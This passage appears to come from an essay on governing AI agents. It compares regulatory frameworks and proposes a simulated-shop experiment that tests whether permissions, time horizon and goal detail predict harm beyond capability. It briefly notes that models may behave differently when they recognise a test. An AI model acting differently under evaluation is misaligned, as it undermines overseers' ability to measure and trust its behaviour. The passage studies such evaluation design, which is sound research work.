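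Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends that, before using an agent, organisations assess its autonomy, its access to sensitive data and other systems, and whether people can reverse its actions. More autonomy is thus a reason for more caution, but the framework doesn't define levels of autonomy that each add a new duty. Shavit and colleagues similarly recommend practices such as monitoring agents and keeping a way to stop them, without specifying how much agency calls for each practice.

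Laws come closer to grading a system's directness of impact than its agency as a whole. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. Each law sets a threshold at which responsibilities change, and neither requires anyone to measure goal-directedness. These laws are evidence that legislators can base a rule on one characteristic of agency, but not that this characteristic predicts harm better than capability does.

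### A test that holds the model fixed

An experiment could use a simulated version of the furniture shop, with software playing the customers and suppliers. The researchers would run each model under every combination of three settings:

| Setting | Lower agency | Higher agency |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A person approves each email, price and payment | The software acts by itself |
| Horizon | It pursues sales over one day | It pursues sales over thirty days |
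| Goal detail | The owner lists the steps | The owner states only the sales target |

This gives eight versions of the shop. All eight would use the same model and tools and serve the same number of customers, so that software with a longer horizon wouldn't do more damage simply by dealing with more people. The approvals would need real reviewers with a normal workload.

Before starting, the researchers would list the harms to count, including false descriptions, wrongful charges, leaked addresses and deleted records. Judges who didn't know the settings would record how often each harm occurred, how much damage it did and how long it took to appear. They would also record sales, because software that did nothing would look safe if they counted only harms.

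Testing one model could show whether the settings matter, but showing whether they improve on a forecast based on capability would require many models, perhaps twenty, with a wide range of capability scores. Some should have similar scores but come from different developers, to show how much propensity matters.

The experiment would be feasible. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 runs at each level of a setting. Every run tests all three settings at once, so about 2,300 runs would be enough, or 115 for each model. If each supervised run needed twenty one-minute approvals, reviewers would work for about 380 hours. Testing whether two settings increase each other's effect on harm would take roughly four times as many runs, for an effect of the same size.

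The researchers would then build one forecast from capability scores alone and another that also included the settings, and compare the two on models not used to build either. The comparison should include the harm rates themselves, because when harm is rare, an important difference in risk can barely change a single accuracy score. Suppose 1% of low-agency runs and 7% of high-agency runs cause harm, with equal numbers of each. Forecasting 4% for every run gives an average squared error of 0.0384. Forecasting the correct rate for each group reduces it only to 0.0375, even though one group causes harm seven times as often.

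Different results would favour different views:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Harm varies with capability, and the settings add nothing | Sorting risks by capability |
| All three settings raise harm, and including them improves forecasts for new models | Sorting risks by agency |
| Only permissions matter | Rules about approval and access, without a general scale of agency |
| The settings matter only for highly capable models | Rules that combine capability with agency |
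| Models with similar scores and the same settings differ widely | Tests of propensity |

To test the view that people and institutions matter most, the researchers could give the same model to many real companies, let each one set up the shop, and record the settings it chose. If losses still differed greatly between companies with the same settings, staffing, training or incentives would probably explain more than the software's agency. If the differences disappeared once the researchers accounted for the settings, the companies would have affected losses mainly through how much agency they gave the software.

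A simulation can't reproduce slow changes in a market or a community, and models may behave differently if they recognise a test. A simulation also assigns agency at random, whereas owners choose how much to give a system. A careful owner might leave software unsupervised only where mistakes do little harm, so high-agency deployments could have the fewest serious accidents even if agency makes any given task more dangerous. Forecasting harm in real use would therefore also require a register of deployments. It would record each system's capability scores, permissions, horizon and instructions at the start, then follow every deployment for a year or more, including those where nothing went wrong.
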